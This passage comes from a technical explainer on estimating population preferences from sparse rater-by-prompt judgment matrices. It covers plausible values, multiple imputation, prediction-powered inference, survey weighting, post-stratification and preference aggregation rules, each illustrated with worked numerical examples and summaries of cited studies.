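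These random draws, called plausible values, describe groups well but individuals poorly. In this example, a draw has an expected squared error of 1, twice that of the best guess.

### How NAEP and PISA make plausible values

Jewsbury, Jia and Gonzalez (2024), in *Considerations for the use of plausible values in large-scale assessments*, describe how testing agencies produce these draws:

1. The agency fits a response model, such as the two-parameter logistic model, to the students' answers.
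2. It fits a population model, which predicts ability from background variables x, such as gender and type of school. Ability is normally distributed around the prediction.
3. For each student, it multiplies the two together: p(θ | answers, x) ∝ P(answers | θ) × p(θ | x). The result is the student's posterior distribution.
4. It draws between five and 20 values from that distribution. For each set of draws, it also varies the coefficients of the population model at random, because they are estimates too.

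The population model has to include any groups that researchers may later want to compare. Suppose half the raters in the example are older, with a mean θ of 0.5, and half are younger, with a mean of −0.5. If the model leaves out age, it pulls everyone halfway towards the overall mean of zero. The older raters' draws then average 0.25 and the younger raters' −0.25, so the gap is half its true size. The variance of all the draws is still 1, so checking that variance would not reveal the error. A model that includes age pulls each person towards the mean of their own group and preserves the gap.

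von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy, in *What are plausible values and why are they useful?*, tested this in a simulation with the same design as Gonzalez and Rutkowski's, which compared artificial students from high-status and low-status families. The table shows their results when each student answered only eight questions.

| Method | Gap between the groups | Standard deviation within the high-status group |
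|---|---|---|
| True abilities | 1.40 | 0.72 |
| Best guesses, status left out | 1.11 | 0.66 |
| Best guesses, status included | 1.37 | 0.53 |
| Plausible values, status included | 1.35 | 0.69 |

Including status almost restored the gap, but it made the best guesses within each group even more alike. Only the plausible values came close on both measures.

Family status is relevant to estimating ability because the same test score implies different average ability in the two groups. Among students with four correct answers out of eight, the high-status ones were half a point more able on average, because more of them had been unlucky. Using family status to score an individual is still unfair, since two students with identical answers can get different plausible values because of their backgrounds. This is one reason Jewsbury and colleagues warn against using plausible values as personal scores.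 A company that imputed raters' tastes from their age or country should be equally careful about using the results to judge or personalise for any one rater.

### Common mistakes with plausible values

The correct way to estimate the share of raters above 1 is to calculate it separately for each set of draws and then average the results. In their guidance for researchers who download assessment data, Jewsbury and colleagues discuss the tempting shortcut of averaging each person's plausible values and analysing the averages. This gives the right mean for a group, but it removes much of the variation that the draws were meant to restore. With five draws per rater in the example above, the averages would put 9.8% of raters above 1, and with more draws the figure would fall towards 7.9%.

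Using only one set of imputed values gives the right answer on average, but it is less precise, and the analyst can't measure the uncertainty from imputation. Jewsbury and colleagues accept using one set to plot a graph, provided that everyone's value comes from the same set.

Researchers can also pair the wrong values when they correlate two school subjects. An agency draws a student's first mathematics value together with the first reading value, so pairing the first mathematics value with the second reading value makes the correlation too low. The same would apply to draws for a rater's taste in coding answers and in essays.

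### Combining several completed datasets

Plausible values are a form of multiple imputation, which Rubin developed for surveys with missing answers. The psychometrician Robert Mislevy extended it to ability in 1991 by treating ability as a variable missing for everyone. An analyst could apply the method to a rater-by-prompt matrix. They would fit a model to the collected judgments, draw a set of parameters from the range the data allow, and fill every empty cell with a random draw. Repeating the draws M times gives M complete matrices, and the analyst reports the average result across them.

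Rubin's rule gives the variance of that average:

T = W + (1 + 1/M) × B.

W is the ordinary sampling variance, averaged over the completed datasets. B is the variance among the M results, which measures how much the answer depends on the values filled in for missing judgments. The extra B/M accounts for the slight randomness left when averaging only a few random versions.

Suppose the estimated share of people who prefer response A is 0.52, 0.55, 0.50, 0.54 and 0.49 in five completed datasets, and each estimate has a sampling variance of 0.0004.

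- The average is 0.52.
- The squared distances from it add up to 0.0026, so B = 0.0026 / 4 = 0.00065.
- T = 0.0004 + 1.2 × 0.00065 = 0.00118.
- The standard error is √0.00118, or about 0.034.

An analyst who used only one of these datasets and treated its imputed values as real would report a standard error of 0.02. The 95% confidence interval should run from about 0.45 to 0.59, or slightly wider if it accounts for estimating B from only five datasets. More imputations would hardly narrow it, because even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 0.032. Two-thirds of the variance comes from the missing judgments, so only collecting more of them would narrow the interval much.

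### The reward model as a single imputation

A reward model also fills in the matrix, although developers don't usually describe it that way. Since it has no term for the rater, it assigns the same probability of choosing A to every empty cell in a column, with no estimate of how wrong that probability might be.

This makes results based on reward models look more certain than they are. Suppose a developer uses one to compare two language models on 10,000 prompts, and the newer model wins 55% of the time. If the prompts are independent, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.005. But the reward model learned from a particular group of raters, and a different group might have produced a different result. If the win rate has a standard deviation of 0.03 across reward models trained on different samples of raters, five such models would give

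T = 0.005² + 1.2 × 0.03² = 0.0011,

and a standard error of 0.033. Testing on a million prompts would reduce only the first term, which is already tiny.

The 0.03 is an illustration, but a developer could measure the real figure by resampling the raters and training a new reward model on each sample. Retraining on the same judgments with a different random seed would not be enough, because the raters would be the same each time. Neither method would reveal a bias that all the reward models share.

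The lack of spread also hides minorities. Suppose 30% of raters always choose the concise response and 70% never do. The reward model then predicts a probability of 0.3 on every prompt. If an analyst fills each empty cell with the more likely choice, the minority disappears. Filling the cells with random draws at a probability of 0.3 gives the right share on each prompt, but makes each rater's imputed choices independent of one another. Over ten prompts, 30% of real raters would choose the concise response every time, but only about six in a million imputed raters would. To preserve the minority, the imputation model must include a term for each rater's taste, and each completed matrix must use a single random draw of that term for all of a rater's missing cells.

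In *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions*, Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested three methods that predict each rater's missing labels from patterns in the existing ones. They used six datasets covering subjects such as offensiveness, politeness and sentiment. In the largest, 304 raters had labelled 45,223 texts, with about three labels per text, so 99% of the cells in the rater-by-item table were empty. The method they examined most closely, a neural network for completing such tables, reduced the variance of the labels in all six datasets.

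Training a model on the filled tables generally made its predictions worse. Imputed labels helped in one case, when the researchers added them to prompts asking ChatGPT to predict the answers of people who had labelled very few texts. The language models in this study are now old, but the loss of variance doesn't depend on them, because any method that puts a single best prediction in each cell should reduce variance.

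### Language models as simulated raters

Another way to fill a cell is to give a language model a description of the rater and ask what that person would say. This needs no earlier judgments on the prompt, so it could fill empty columns. However, it is hard to tell whether the answers are accurate, since the model may have seen published survey results during training.

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, avoided this problem by registering their predictions before the survey. They built 1,271 simulated residents of the Baltimore area, each based on one real person's background and answers to 258 questions in 2025. GPT-4.1 then predicted how these people would answer 22 new questions, and 1,161 residents answered the same questions in 2026.

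| What the simulation predicted for each question | Rank correlation with the human results |
|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 |
| Variance of answers | 0.31 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 |

The simulated residents agreed with one another too much. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average variance of their answers was 0.06, compared with 0.10 for real people. Fine-tuning the model on an earlier survey improved its ranking of the questions by variance, but the variance was still too low. The failure on political differences is harder to interpret, because conservatives and liberals differed little on these mostly local questions and the correlation between two random halves of the human sample was only 0.35.

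The typical error in a question's average was 0.06, but some predictions were much further off. For how often people walk, the simulation predicted 0.30 and the true figure was 0.67. An analyst with only the simulated answers would not have known which predictions to distrust. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may well do better, but the same check would still be necessary.

The value of a simulation also varies with the subject. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) measures how many real observations a language model's prior knowledge is worth. On a US household survey, the number ranged from about 20 for predicting hourly wages to about 600 for homeownership.

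Simulations can use real answers where some exist. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), three language models predicted missing survey answers when about 20%, 50% or 80% of the human answers were available. They generally did better than simpler methods based on how similar the questions' wording was.

### Correcting predictions with human judgments

Biased predictions can still be useful if a random sample of human judgments is available to correct them. Prediction-powered inference measures the predictions' average error on that sample and subtracts it from the prediction-based estimate. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) traces the idea to the difference estimator, an older tool from survey statistics.

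Let f be a prediction from a simulated rater or a reward model. Suppose there are N cells with only a prediction, and n cells with both a prediction and a human judgment y. The estimate of the average human judgment is

(1/N) Σⱼ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ ( yᵢ − f(xᵢ) ),

where x describes the rater, the prompt and the responses. The first sum is over the N cells and the second over the n cells.

To see why this is unbiased, let μ be the true average judgment and F the average prediction over the whole population of cells. On average, the first term equals F and the second equals μ − F, so their sum equals μ whatever F is. If the predictions are 12 points too high on average, the second term subtracts 12 points on average.

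The cancellation requires both sets of cells to represent the same population and the predictor to be independent of the n human judgments. A reward model usually fits its own training judgments better than new ones, so using the training judgments for the correction would make its errors look too small. A developer who wants to correct a reward model therefore has to keep some randomly chosen judgments out of training.

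### Can the correction make things worse?

The correction removes bias, but it can add noise. Suppose an AI judge predicts choices for 10,000 cells, and both the AI judge and people rate another 500. In the 500, the AI judge chooses response A 70% of the time, people choose it 58% of the time, and the two agree in 70% of cells. If the AI judge chooses A in 71% of the 10,000 cells, the corrected estimate is 0.71 + (0.58 − 0.70) = 0.59.

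If all the cells are independent, the variance of this estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n.

Here Var(y − f) is 0.286, while the variance of the human judgments alone is 0.244, so using the AI judge has made the estimate less precise.

The solution is to give the predictions less weight. The tuned version, known as PPI++, is

human average + λ × (average prediction in the N cells − average prediction in the n cells).

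Setting λ to 0 ignores the predictions, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The analyst chooses the λ that minimises the estimated variance. In this example, λ is about 0.38.

| Method | Standard error | Equivalent number of human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgments alone | 0.022 | 500 |
| Correction with λ = 1 | 0.024 | 410 |
| Correction with λ = 0.38 | 0.021 | 575 |

Adding 10,000 free predictions that are right 70% of the time improves precision about as much as adding 75 human judgments. The gain is limited by how well the predictions track differences between cells. If the predictions explain a share R² of the variance in human judgments, and the number of predictions N is very large, n human judgments give the same precision as n / (1 − R²) judgments without predictions. An R² of 0.10 is therefore equivalent to having 11% more judgments, and an R² of 0.40 to having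 67% more. Once N is large, reducing the error much further requires more human judgments, unless the predictions themselves improve.

These standard errors also assume that no rater or prompt appears more than once. If any do, the analyst should resample raters and prompts, as for human data.

### What the experiments found

In practice, the gains have been small. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used four methods to simulate answers to three survey questions, on diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Without correction, the estimated averages were wrong by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. A tuned correction using 100 human answers reduced the errors to between 3% and 5%.

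However, the predictions added little precision to those 100 answers. Averaged over the three questions, each method's gain was equivalent to having 1% to 7% more human answers, and the best single result was equivalent to 14% more. Fixing λ at 1 reduced precision as much as losing about a third or more of the human answers would, so λ had to be tuned.

Correcting the overall average did not help every group. On the diet question, the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%, while the errors for the other six groups examined fell. A single correction shifts every group's predictions in the same direction, which makes them worse for a group whose predictions were already about right. An analyst who wants an unbiased figure for a minority needs a random sample of human judgments from that minority.

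Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 human answers between improving the simulation and correcting it. The error was lowest when they used 200 for fine-tuning and kept 800 for the correction. Fine-tuning on more of them increased precision but also increased bias.

Wei and Zhu ran a much broader test, with 83 outcomes from two large US surveys of opinions and health. They used census data to make predictions for many more people than the surveys covered. Ordinary machine-learning models trained on survey answers increased effective sample size by about 7% to 12%. Language models gave smaller gains. The gains were generally larger for health than for opinions, which is discouraging for preference research.

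Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to real preference data in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They took 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena votes on each of three pairs of language models and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same responses. They then treated only a random 10% of the human votes as available, and repeated this 1,000 times.

Nominal 90% confidence intervals based on the AI judges alone never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. The tuned intervals contained it about 90% of the time in all six, but they were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. By the usual formula, a plain average of the same 41 to 49 human votes would give an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so adding the AI judges apparently gave no more information than using the human votes alone.

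One reason for small gains is that an AI judge may be accurate on some prompts and misleading on others. Suppose its choices correlate positively with people's on coding prompts and equally negatively on essays. The overall correlation is zero, so tuning sets λ to 0 and discards all the judge's predictions. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, propose using predictions only where they help, which here would be on coding prompts. The estimate remains unbiased as long as the analyst applies the same filter to cells with and without human judgments.

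According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work on AI evaluation assumes that the choice of which cells to send to people doesn't depend on earlier votes. Ranking sites may break that assumption by showing closely matched models more often, in which case they need a method that doesn't rely on it.

### When imputation fails

Multiple imputation fails when judgments are missing not at random. Suppose opinion is evenly split between A and B, but 90% of people who prefer A answer the question and only 60% of those who prefer B do. A then gets 60% of the answers. An imputation model fitted to those answers will fill the gaps in each dataset with about 60% for A. The completed datasets will agree closely, so Rubin's rule will give a small standard error around the wrong figure. Prediction-powered inference has the same weakness if its human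 sample includes only people who chose to answer.

The analyst can at least calculate how much the missing judgments could matter. A quarter of the people in this example did not answer. A's true share would be 45% if none of them preferred A and 70% if all of them did. Following up with a random sample of the people who skipped the question would narrow that range if they answered.

Imputation can also introduce an unsupported relation between prompts that nobody has judged together. Suppose one group of raters judges a coding prompt and another judges an essay prompt, and half of each group prefers the concise response. The share of people who would prefer it on both could be anything from 0% to 50%. A model that treats the two preferences as independent will put this share at 25% in every completed dataset, while a model that assumes a single taste for brevity affects both will put it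 higher. The data cannot show which is right, and the variation among either model's imputations will not reveal the problem.

*Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) addresses the case where two raters have no items in common. It proposes adding raters who label some of the same items as each of the two, then using those overlaps to infer how the two raters' labels relate. This inference assumes that each item has a correct label, which preference prompts often lack.

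Even with plenty of overlap, an imputation model can erase the relation an analyst wants to study. Suppose older raters prefer concise answers more than younger raters do, and this gap is ten points larger on coding prompts than on essays. If the model includes separate effects for age and topic but no interaction between them, the imputed cells will show the same age gap on both topics. With real judgments in only 5% of the matrix, the ten-point difference would shrink to about half a point in the completed data. The analyst might then conclude that age matters equally on every topic, even though the imputation model produced that pattern.

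Statisticians call an imputation model congenial if it allows for everything in the later analysis. This is why NAEP and PISA put so many background variables into their population models, usually after condensing them into a smaller set that keeps 80% to 90% of their variation. A company that releases preference data with the missing judgments filled in would likewise have to anticipate other people's questions. It should also mark which judgments came from raters, so that researchers with a question it did not foresee can use those alone.

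## How is a whole population's preference estimated from the incomplete matrix?

Imputation fills gaps for the people who took part, but they may differ from the population a developer wants to serve. A vendor's pool might have too many young graduates, and its programmers might judge most of the coding prompts. An analyst who knows how likely each judgment was to enter the dataset can correct for both problems by giving more weight to judgments that were less likely to be included.

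### Weighting by inverse probability

A judgment enters the matrix only if a person joins the pool and a prompt then reaches that person. Its probability is the product of the two steps:

π(j, p) = P(person j joins) × P(prompt p reaches j, given that j has joined).

Each observed judgment is weighted by 1/π(j, p), where π(j, p) is the probability that it is observed. Weighted totals are then correct on average, because a judgment y contributes y/π with probability π and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is π × y/π = y.

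In the earlier example, two equal groups chose the concise response with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, so the population figure was 0.55. The first group supplied 90% of the coding judgments, which gave 0.75. That split could arise if people in the first group were three times as likely to join the pool and, once in it, three times as likely to receive a coding prompt. Correcting for only one of these steps would leave a 75–25 split and an estimate of 0.675. To correct for both, each judgment from the second group must count nine times as much as one from the first. Scaled to average 1 over the dataset, the weights are

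0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556 and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5,

and the weighted share is 0.9 × 0.556 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

The correction costs precision, because half of the total weight now rests on a tenth of the judgments. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². For 1,000 judgments it is

1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) = 360.

If each judgment comes from a different rater, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 360 randomly sampled people. Its standard error is about 0.026, compared with 0.016 for a random sample of 1,000.

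Weighting is therefore worthwhile only if it removes enough bias. With 1,000 judgments and a 90–10 split, it reduces the expected squared error only if the two groups' probabilities differ by more than about five percentage points. With 100,000 judgments, a difference of about half a percentage point is enough. Some analysts compromise by capping the weights. In this example, a cap of 2 would raise the effective sample to 72% of the judgments, but it would also move the estimate back up to 0.66.

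LM Arena weights its votes in a similar way, but for pairs of models, as *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes. The site shows some pairs more often than others to reduce uncertainty in the ranking, then divides each vote's term in the log-likelihood by the probability of showing that pair, so that the choice of pairs doesn't distort the ranking. This weighting doesn't adjust for the mix of visitors, because the site chooses pairs without regard to who is voting.

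### Do weights work in a large reward model?

To train a reward model on weighted data, a developer multiplies each judgment's term in the log-likelihood by its weight:

(1 / Σᵢ wᵢ) × Σᵢ wᵢ log σ( r(xᵢ, chosenᵢ) − r(xᵢ, rejectedᵢ) ).

If the model gives the concise response the same lead on every coding prompt, this sum is largest when the predicted share equals the weighted share. The lead is then the correct 0.20 points, instead of the 1.10 estimated from the unweighted data.

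A very flexible model may not converge to a common lead. If each prompt has only one judgment, the model can memorise every choice and keep widening the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Each term in the loss then approaches zero, so it makes little difference whether its weight is 0.556 or 5.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found this in image classifiers trained to tell cats from dogs. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the results early in training, but after 1,000 passes over the data they had no clear effect on how many test images the classifier labelled as dogs. A language model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases behaved similarly. Penalising large parameters restored some of the weights' effect, but how much depended on the size of the penalty as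 well as on the weights.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theoretical account of this fading. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, 2021) argues that the cause is the logistic type of loss rather than model size, and proposes a different loss that keeps the weights effective. The Bradley–Terry loss is logistic, so the problem could affect reward models. It should be milder if training stops after one or two passes, or if several raters judge the same pair and disagree, since no model can fit both answers.

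Recent experiments with reward models are more encouraging. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) learned a weight for each training judgment to improve predictions on a small, trusted target set. With LM Arena votes as training data, this cut a 0.5-billion-parameter model's loss on held-out science, mathematics and coding comparisons from 0.663 to 0.557 (guessing would give 0.693). Weights learned at that size also improved models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each trained for a single pass.

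Driss and colleagues chose the weights based on their effect on the target set, so the experiment doesn't show that inverse-probability weights would recover a population's preferences. It does suggest that a developer could instead collect judgments from a small random sample of the population and use those as the target set, without needing to know anyone's probability of joining the pool.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) tested weights based on demographics. It drew panels of 145 people from 1,394 PRISM raters by sortition, the kind of lottery used to select citizens' assemblies. Each panel had to match US adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion. One training run used everyone's judgments but weighted each rater by their chance of being on a panel.

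These weights serve the same purpose as inverse probabilities, because the lottery picks people from scarce groups more often. If a pool has 90 people from one group and ten from another, and every panel takes ten from each, a person's chance of being picked is 1/9 in the first group and 1 in the second. This is the same nine-to-one ratio as in the coding example.

GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers against principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. The weighted 8-billion-parameter model beat the unweighted one 52% of the time, and the difference in their average ranking scores was twice as large as for the 1-billion-parameter models. However, the weighted run also equalised how much each rater contributed before applying the demographic weights, which may explain some or all of the small gain.

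A model trained on just one panel's judgments did better, beating the unweighted model 62% of the time. Sana and colleagues suggest that how the lottery achieves representativeness matters. But they also prove that the single-panel loss, averaged over all possible panels, equals the weighted loss, so representativeness is unlikely to explain why the panel model did so much better than the weighted one. The panel model was trained on only 5,737 comparisons, repeated about 20 times each, while the weighted model was trained on 57,750, repeated about twice each. The panel model kept its lead when trained for fewer steps, but the researchers tested only one draw of the lottery.

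### Post-stratification

Analysts rarely know anyone's chance of joining a pool, but they can compare the pool with a census. Post-stratification divides raters into groups and gives each group the weight

(its share of the population) / (its share of the judgments).

The weights of 0.556 and 5 above fit this formula.

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of weighting on simulated judgments of 3,000 tweets. Half of their simulated population was slow to call a tweet offensive and half was quick to do so. In the skewed dataset, each tweet had six judgments from the slow type and three from the quick type. The weights were 0.75 for the slow type and 1.5 for the quick type, which is twice as large, so the researchers added one copy of each judgment from the quick type and left the rest unchanged.

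Models trained on the skewed data were worse at predicting the share of people who would call a tweet offensive. Copying reduced the error to about the level of a balanced dataset. But the F1 score, which depends only on whether the predicted labels are right, hardly differed between datasets. The same could happen with preferences. The biased estimate of 0.75 and the correct one of 0.55 both imply that the concise response will win, so checking only the winner would not reveal the error.

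For hate speech, which was rare in the data, the method gave a clear benefit only on ambiguous tweets. Copied judgments add no information, so an analyst should not count them as extra people when calculating a standard error.

Pollsters already use post-stratification to study opinions about AI policy. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, applied it to an April 2023 poll of 2,444 US adults, whose topics included regulating AI and pausing some kinds of research.

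### Thin subgroups

Six age bands, four levels of education, two genders and 50 states make 2,400 groups. HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 raters, so a pool of that size would leave most of these groups empty. Multilevel regression with post-stratification, a standard method in opinion polling, uses partial pooling to get round this:

1. Fit a model in which the log-odds of choosing A are the sum of an overall level, an effect for each trait and a small adjustment for each group. The model pulls the effects and adjustments towards zero when there is little data behind them.
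2. Use the model to predict the share choosing A in every group, including groups with no raters.
3. Average the predictions, weighting each group by its size in the census.

Suppose a group has four raters, three of whom choose A, and the effects of their age, education, gender and state predict 50%. If groups typically differ from such predictions by ten percentage points, the weight on the group's own data is roughly

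0.1² / (0.1² + 0.25/4) = 0.14,

and the estimate is 53%. If the group is 2% of the population, using 53% instead of 75% changes the overall figure by only 0.4 points. The population estimate therefore depends little on any one thin group. An estimate for the group itself comes mostly from the model, and anyone reporting it should say so.

With preference data, the model also needs to let the effects vary by type of prompt, as an imputation model does.

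### What weighting cannot correct

All these corrections assume that, within each group, the people who took part resemble those who didn't. Suppose half the people in every age band are AI enthusiasts, who choose the detailed response 70% of the time, and the rest choose it 40% of the time. The true share is 55%. If enthusiasts make up 80% of the raters in every band, the raw share is 64%, and weighting by age leaves it at 64%. Recording how often people use chatbots would help only if a reliable survey shows how common each level of use is in the population.

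For example, the panel that Sana and colleagues drew to represent US adults met every demographic quota, yet only 56 of its 145 members were recorded as taking part from the United States. Restricting location would have left too few raters to choose from, so the researchers did not do it. Each quota also covered only one trait, so a panel could have the right number of older people and of graduates but no older graduates.

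Demographics may also be the wrong traits to weight by. Weighting on a trait corrects the result only to the extent that people who differ on that trait judge differently, and Raj found that demographics explained little of how generously PRISM raters scored.

### Averaging rewards and relabelling

Even a perfectly weighted sample estimates only how often people choose a response, not how strongly they prefer it. If 70% of people value A one point more than B and 30% value B three points more than A, B has the higher average utility, but the sample still gives A 52.6% of single judgments.

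Shirali and colleagues outline a way to aim for average utility directly:

1. Fit a separate reward model for each type of rater.
2. For every response, average the rewards, weighting each type by its share of the population.
3. Relabel each pair in the dataset so that the response with the higher average reward becomes the chosen one.
4. Train the language model on the relabelled pairs with any standard method, such as DPO.

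In the 70/30 population, A's average advantage is −0.2 points, so every such pair gets the label B. Unlike the method that keeps only unanimous pairs, this one uses all the data, but it needs more compute for training and more storage because each type has its own reward model.

The collection must record which rater or type made each judgment, and every type must judge a wide enough range of prompts to fit its reward model. The estimates must also capture how strongly people feel, which usually requires several judgments per rater and the assumption that everyone's choices are equally noisy. The analyst must also know each type's share of the population. If the pool were 80/20 and the analyst used those shares, the average would be +0.2 and the label would flip to A.

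Partial pooling can cause the same mistake. If the minority has few judgments and the model shrinks its preference from three points to two, the average becomes 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.1, and A wins again. A method that improves the estimate for a typical rater can therefore reverse the estimated preference of the population. Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal weights on real data, so it is also unclear whether current datasets can support the first step.

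### Choosing a representative set

Some projects need a short list of responses or opinions rather than a single winner. Polis, an online platform that governments have used for public consultations, lets participants write comments and vote to agree or disagree with other people's. In a Taiwanese consultation on ride-sharing, people submitted 197 comments, and each participant voted on about 5% of them (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022, *Representation with Incomplete Votes*).

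Wiki surveys, which Salganik and Levy described in 2015, also let participants add ideas, but ask them to choose between two ideas at a time. People can answer as many or as few of these questions as they like. An idea's score is the estimated chance that a random participant prefers it to a random alternative. This score is a Borda count, so it doesn't measure average utility.

Listing the comments with the most support can leave out a large minority. If 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, every comment on the list will come from the first set. Polis tries to prevent this by also finding clusters of like-minded participants and showing comments typical of each, but this doesn't guarantee fair representation.

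Halpern and colleagues use a criterion called justified representation. If n people vote and the list has k comments, then whenever n/k people all approve of the same comment, at least one of them must approve of something on the list. With 1,000 participants and a list of ten comments, this applies to any 100 people who all approve of the same comment.

Proportional approval voting, a scoring rule, meets this criterion by giving less credit for each additional comment a person approves of. Someone who approves of one comment on the list adds 1 to the list's score, and someone who approves of two adds 1 + 1/2. In the 51/49 example, a list of two majority comments averages 0.51 × 1.5 = 0.765 per person, while a list with one comment from each side averages 1.

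Calculating these scores requires knowing which comments the same people approve of. Suppose half the participants approve only of comment 1, the other half approve of comments 2 and 3, and the list has two places. The list must include comment 1, but all three comments have 50% support, so only people who vote on at least two of them can show which one is different. With 197 comments there are 19,306 pairs, and nobody knows beforehand which ones matter.

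The problem gets much worse for longer lists. Halpern and colleagues prove that, for some list lengths, any method that fixes all its questions in advance needs a number of voters that grows at least as fast as m¹¹, where m is the number of comments. At that rate, doubling the comments multiplies the voters needed by about 2,000.

Choosing questions based on earlier votes makes the task manageable. The method starts with any k comments and shows each new participant those comments along with some others. It estimates how much each outside comment would add to the score, adds the best one, removes the one that contributes least, and repeats until no addition would help much. The number of voters needed grows only slightly faster than m, although it can grow as k⁶.

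In tests on 13 Polis datasets, with 20 votes per participant and lists of five, seven or ten comments, a more efficient version met a sufficient condition for fair representation in 83% of cases. Picking the most popular comments met the condition in only 62%, even with everyone's votes on every comment. The tests required first filling in the missing votes with a statistical model, which may have made participants look more alike than they were.

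In a test on Reddit votes, when the ten most popular comments were picked, about 25% of people approved of at most one of them. The proposed method reduced that share to under 10% with complete votes, and the version that used only 20 votes per person gave similar results.

### Representation on a leaderboard

Haghtalab and colleagues apply a related idea to rankings of AI models. A top-k list is locally stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. They compare two populations choosing among six models, a to f. In one, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in the reverse order. In the other, opinions are more mixed and everyone's favourite is a, b or c.

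Both populations give the same result for every pair of models, so a Bradley–Terry leaderboard puts a, b and c on top in both. Those three suit the mixed population, but in the divided one 40% of users prefer f to all three, more than the third that local stability allows. Telling the populations apart requires several comparisons from the same user. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (2024) studies the related problem of choosing a single winner from incomplete rankings.

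The algorithm of Haghtalab and colleagues builds the list in rounds, each time adding models for users whom the earlier choices served poorly. The number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to the list's length, k. The proven bound is weak because it limits the dissatisfied share of users to about 16/k, which is more than 100% for any list of fewer than 16 models. For a full ranking, the factor is about 64 instead of 16.

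The algorithm did much better in simulations based on LM Arena data, with 20 models and users grouped by prompt category. When users within a category had very similar tastes, the Bradley–Terry ranking broke local stability for the top four and top five, while the algorithm's rankings were stable at every length. The simulated users had fixed preferences and always answered consistently. The algorithm has to choose each user's next comparison, so it won't work on the existing log of votes.

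### Average, majority or minority protection?

Which of these aggregates is right is partly a moral question. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader, who value summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Likes long | Likes short | Slightly prefers medium | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

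A short or long summary gives the highest average utility, but standard training favours the medium one. Shirali and colleagues regard this as promoting mediocrity. A supporter of majority rule would call medium the right answer, because two-thirds of readers prefer it to short and two-thirds prefer it to long. The medium summary also leaves no reader more than three points below their favourite, whereas a short or long one would leave someone four points below.

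Average utility counts everyone equally and takes account of how much they care, so a few people whom a response would seriously harm can outweigh many who slightly like it. However, it requires comparing strength of feeling between people, and it gives extra influence to anyone who exaggerates. Majority rule avoids both problems, but it allows 51% of people to seriously harm the rest for a trivial gain.

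The proof by Shirali and colleagues in favour of weighted averages applies only to rules that score each response using nothing but the utilities people get from it. It doesn't cover a rule that minimises the largest loss, because each person's loss is measured against their favourite response. Such a rule protects minorities, but in an extreme case it would make 99% of people lose one point to spare the other 1% a loss of three.

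Much of the conflict disappears if a product can offer several responses. Showing readers both the short and the long summary would give two-thirds of them their favourite and raise average utility to 2.67. Any list with only one place satisfies local stability, because no model can be preferred by more than 100% of users.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three further goals: covering all the defensible views on a question, following a viewpoint the user specifies, and giving answers in the same proportions as the population holds them. Under the third goal, if 50% of people want a city to expand its car-free streets broadly, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, a model should give those answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

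The answer format also affects what a dataset can be used for. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants marked each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people randomly assigned to each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, which a forced choice would have hidden. Chua and colleagues interpret this as evidence of different cultural and historical perspectives. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would produce the same pattern on about 80% of prompts. With three raters per prompt, the result shows that people found most responses acceptable, but not that distinct groups favoured different ones.

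The table lists the minimum a sparse design needs for each goal, assuming the collector samples people at random or can weight them properly.

| Goal | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| How often people choose A over B, or the mix of answers they give | One per rater |
| Majority's choice | One per rater if people choose consistently, and several on the same pair if they waver |
| Average utility | Usually several per rater, with identifiers, or enough from each known type to fit its rewards |
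| Smallest possible largest loss | As for average utility, with enough raters in every group that might lose |
| Representative list | Votes by each person on several candidates, ideally chosen in the light of earlier votes |

With so few votes per visitor, LM Arena's public log supports only the top row, and only for the people who visit the site.

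## Which allocation schemes work best for which purpose?

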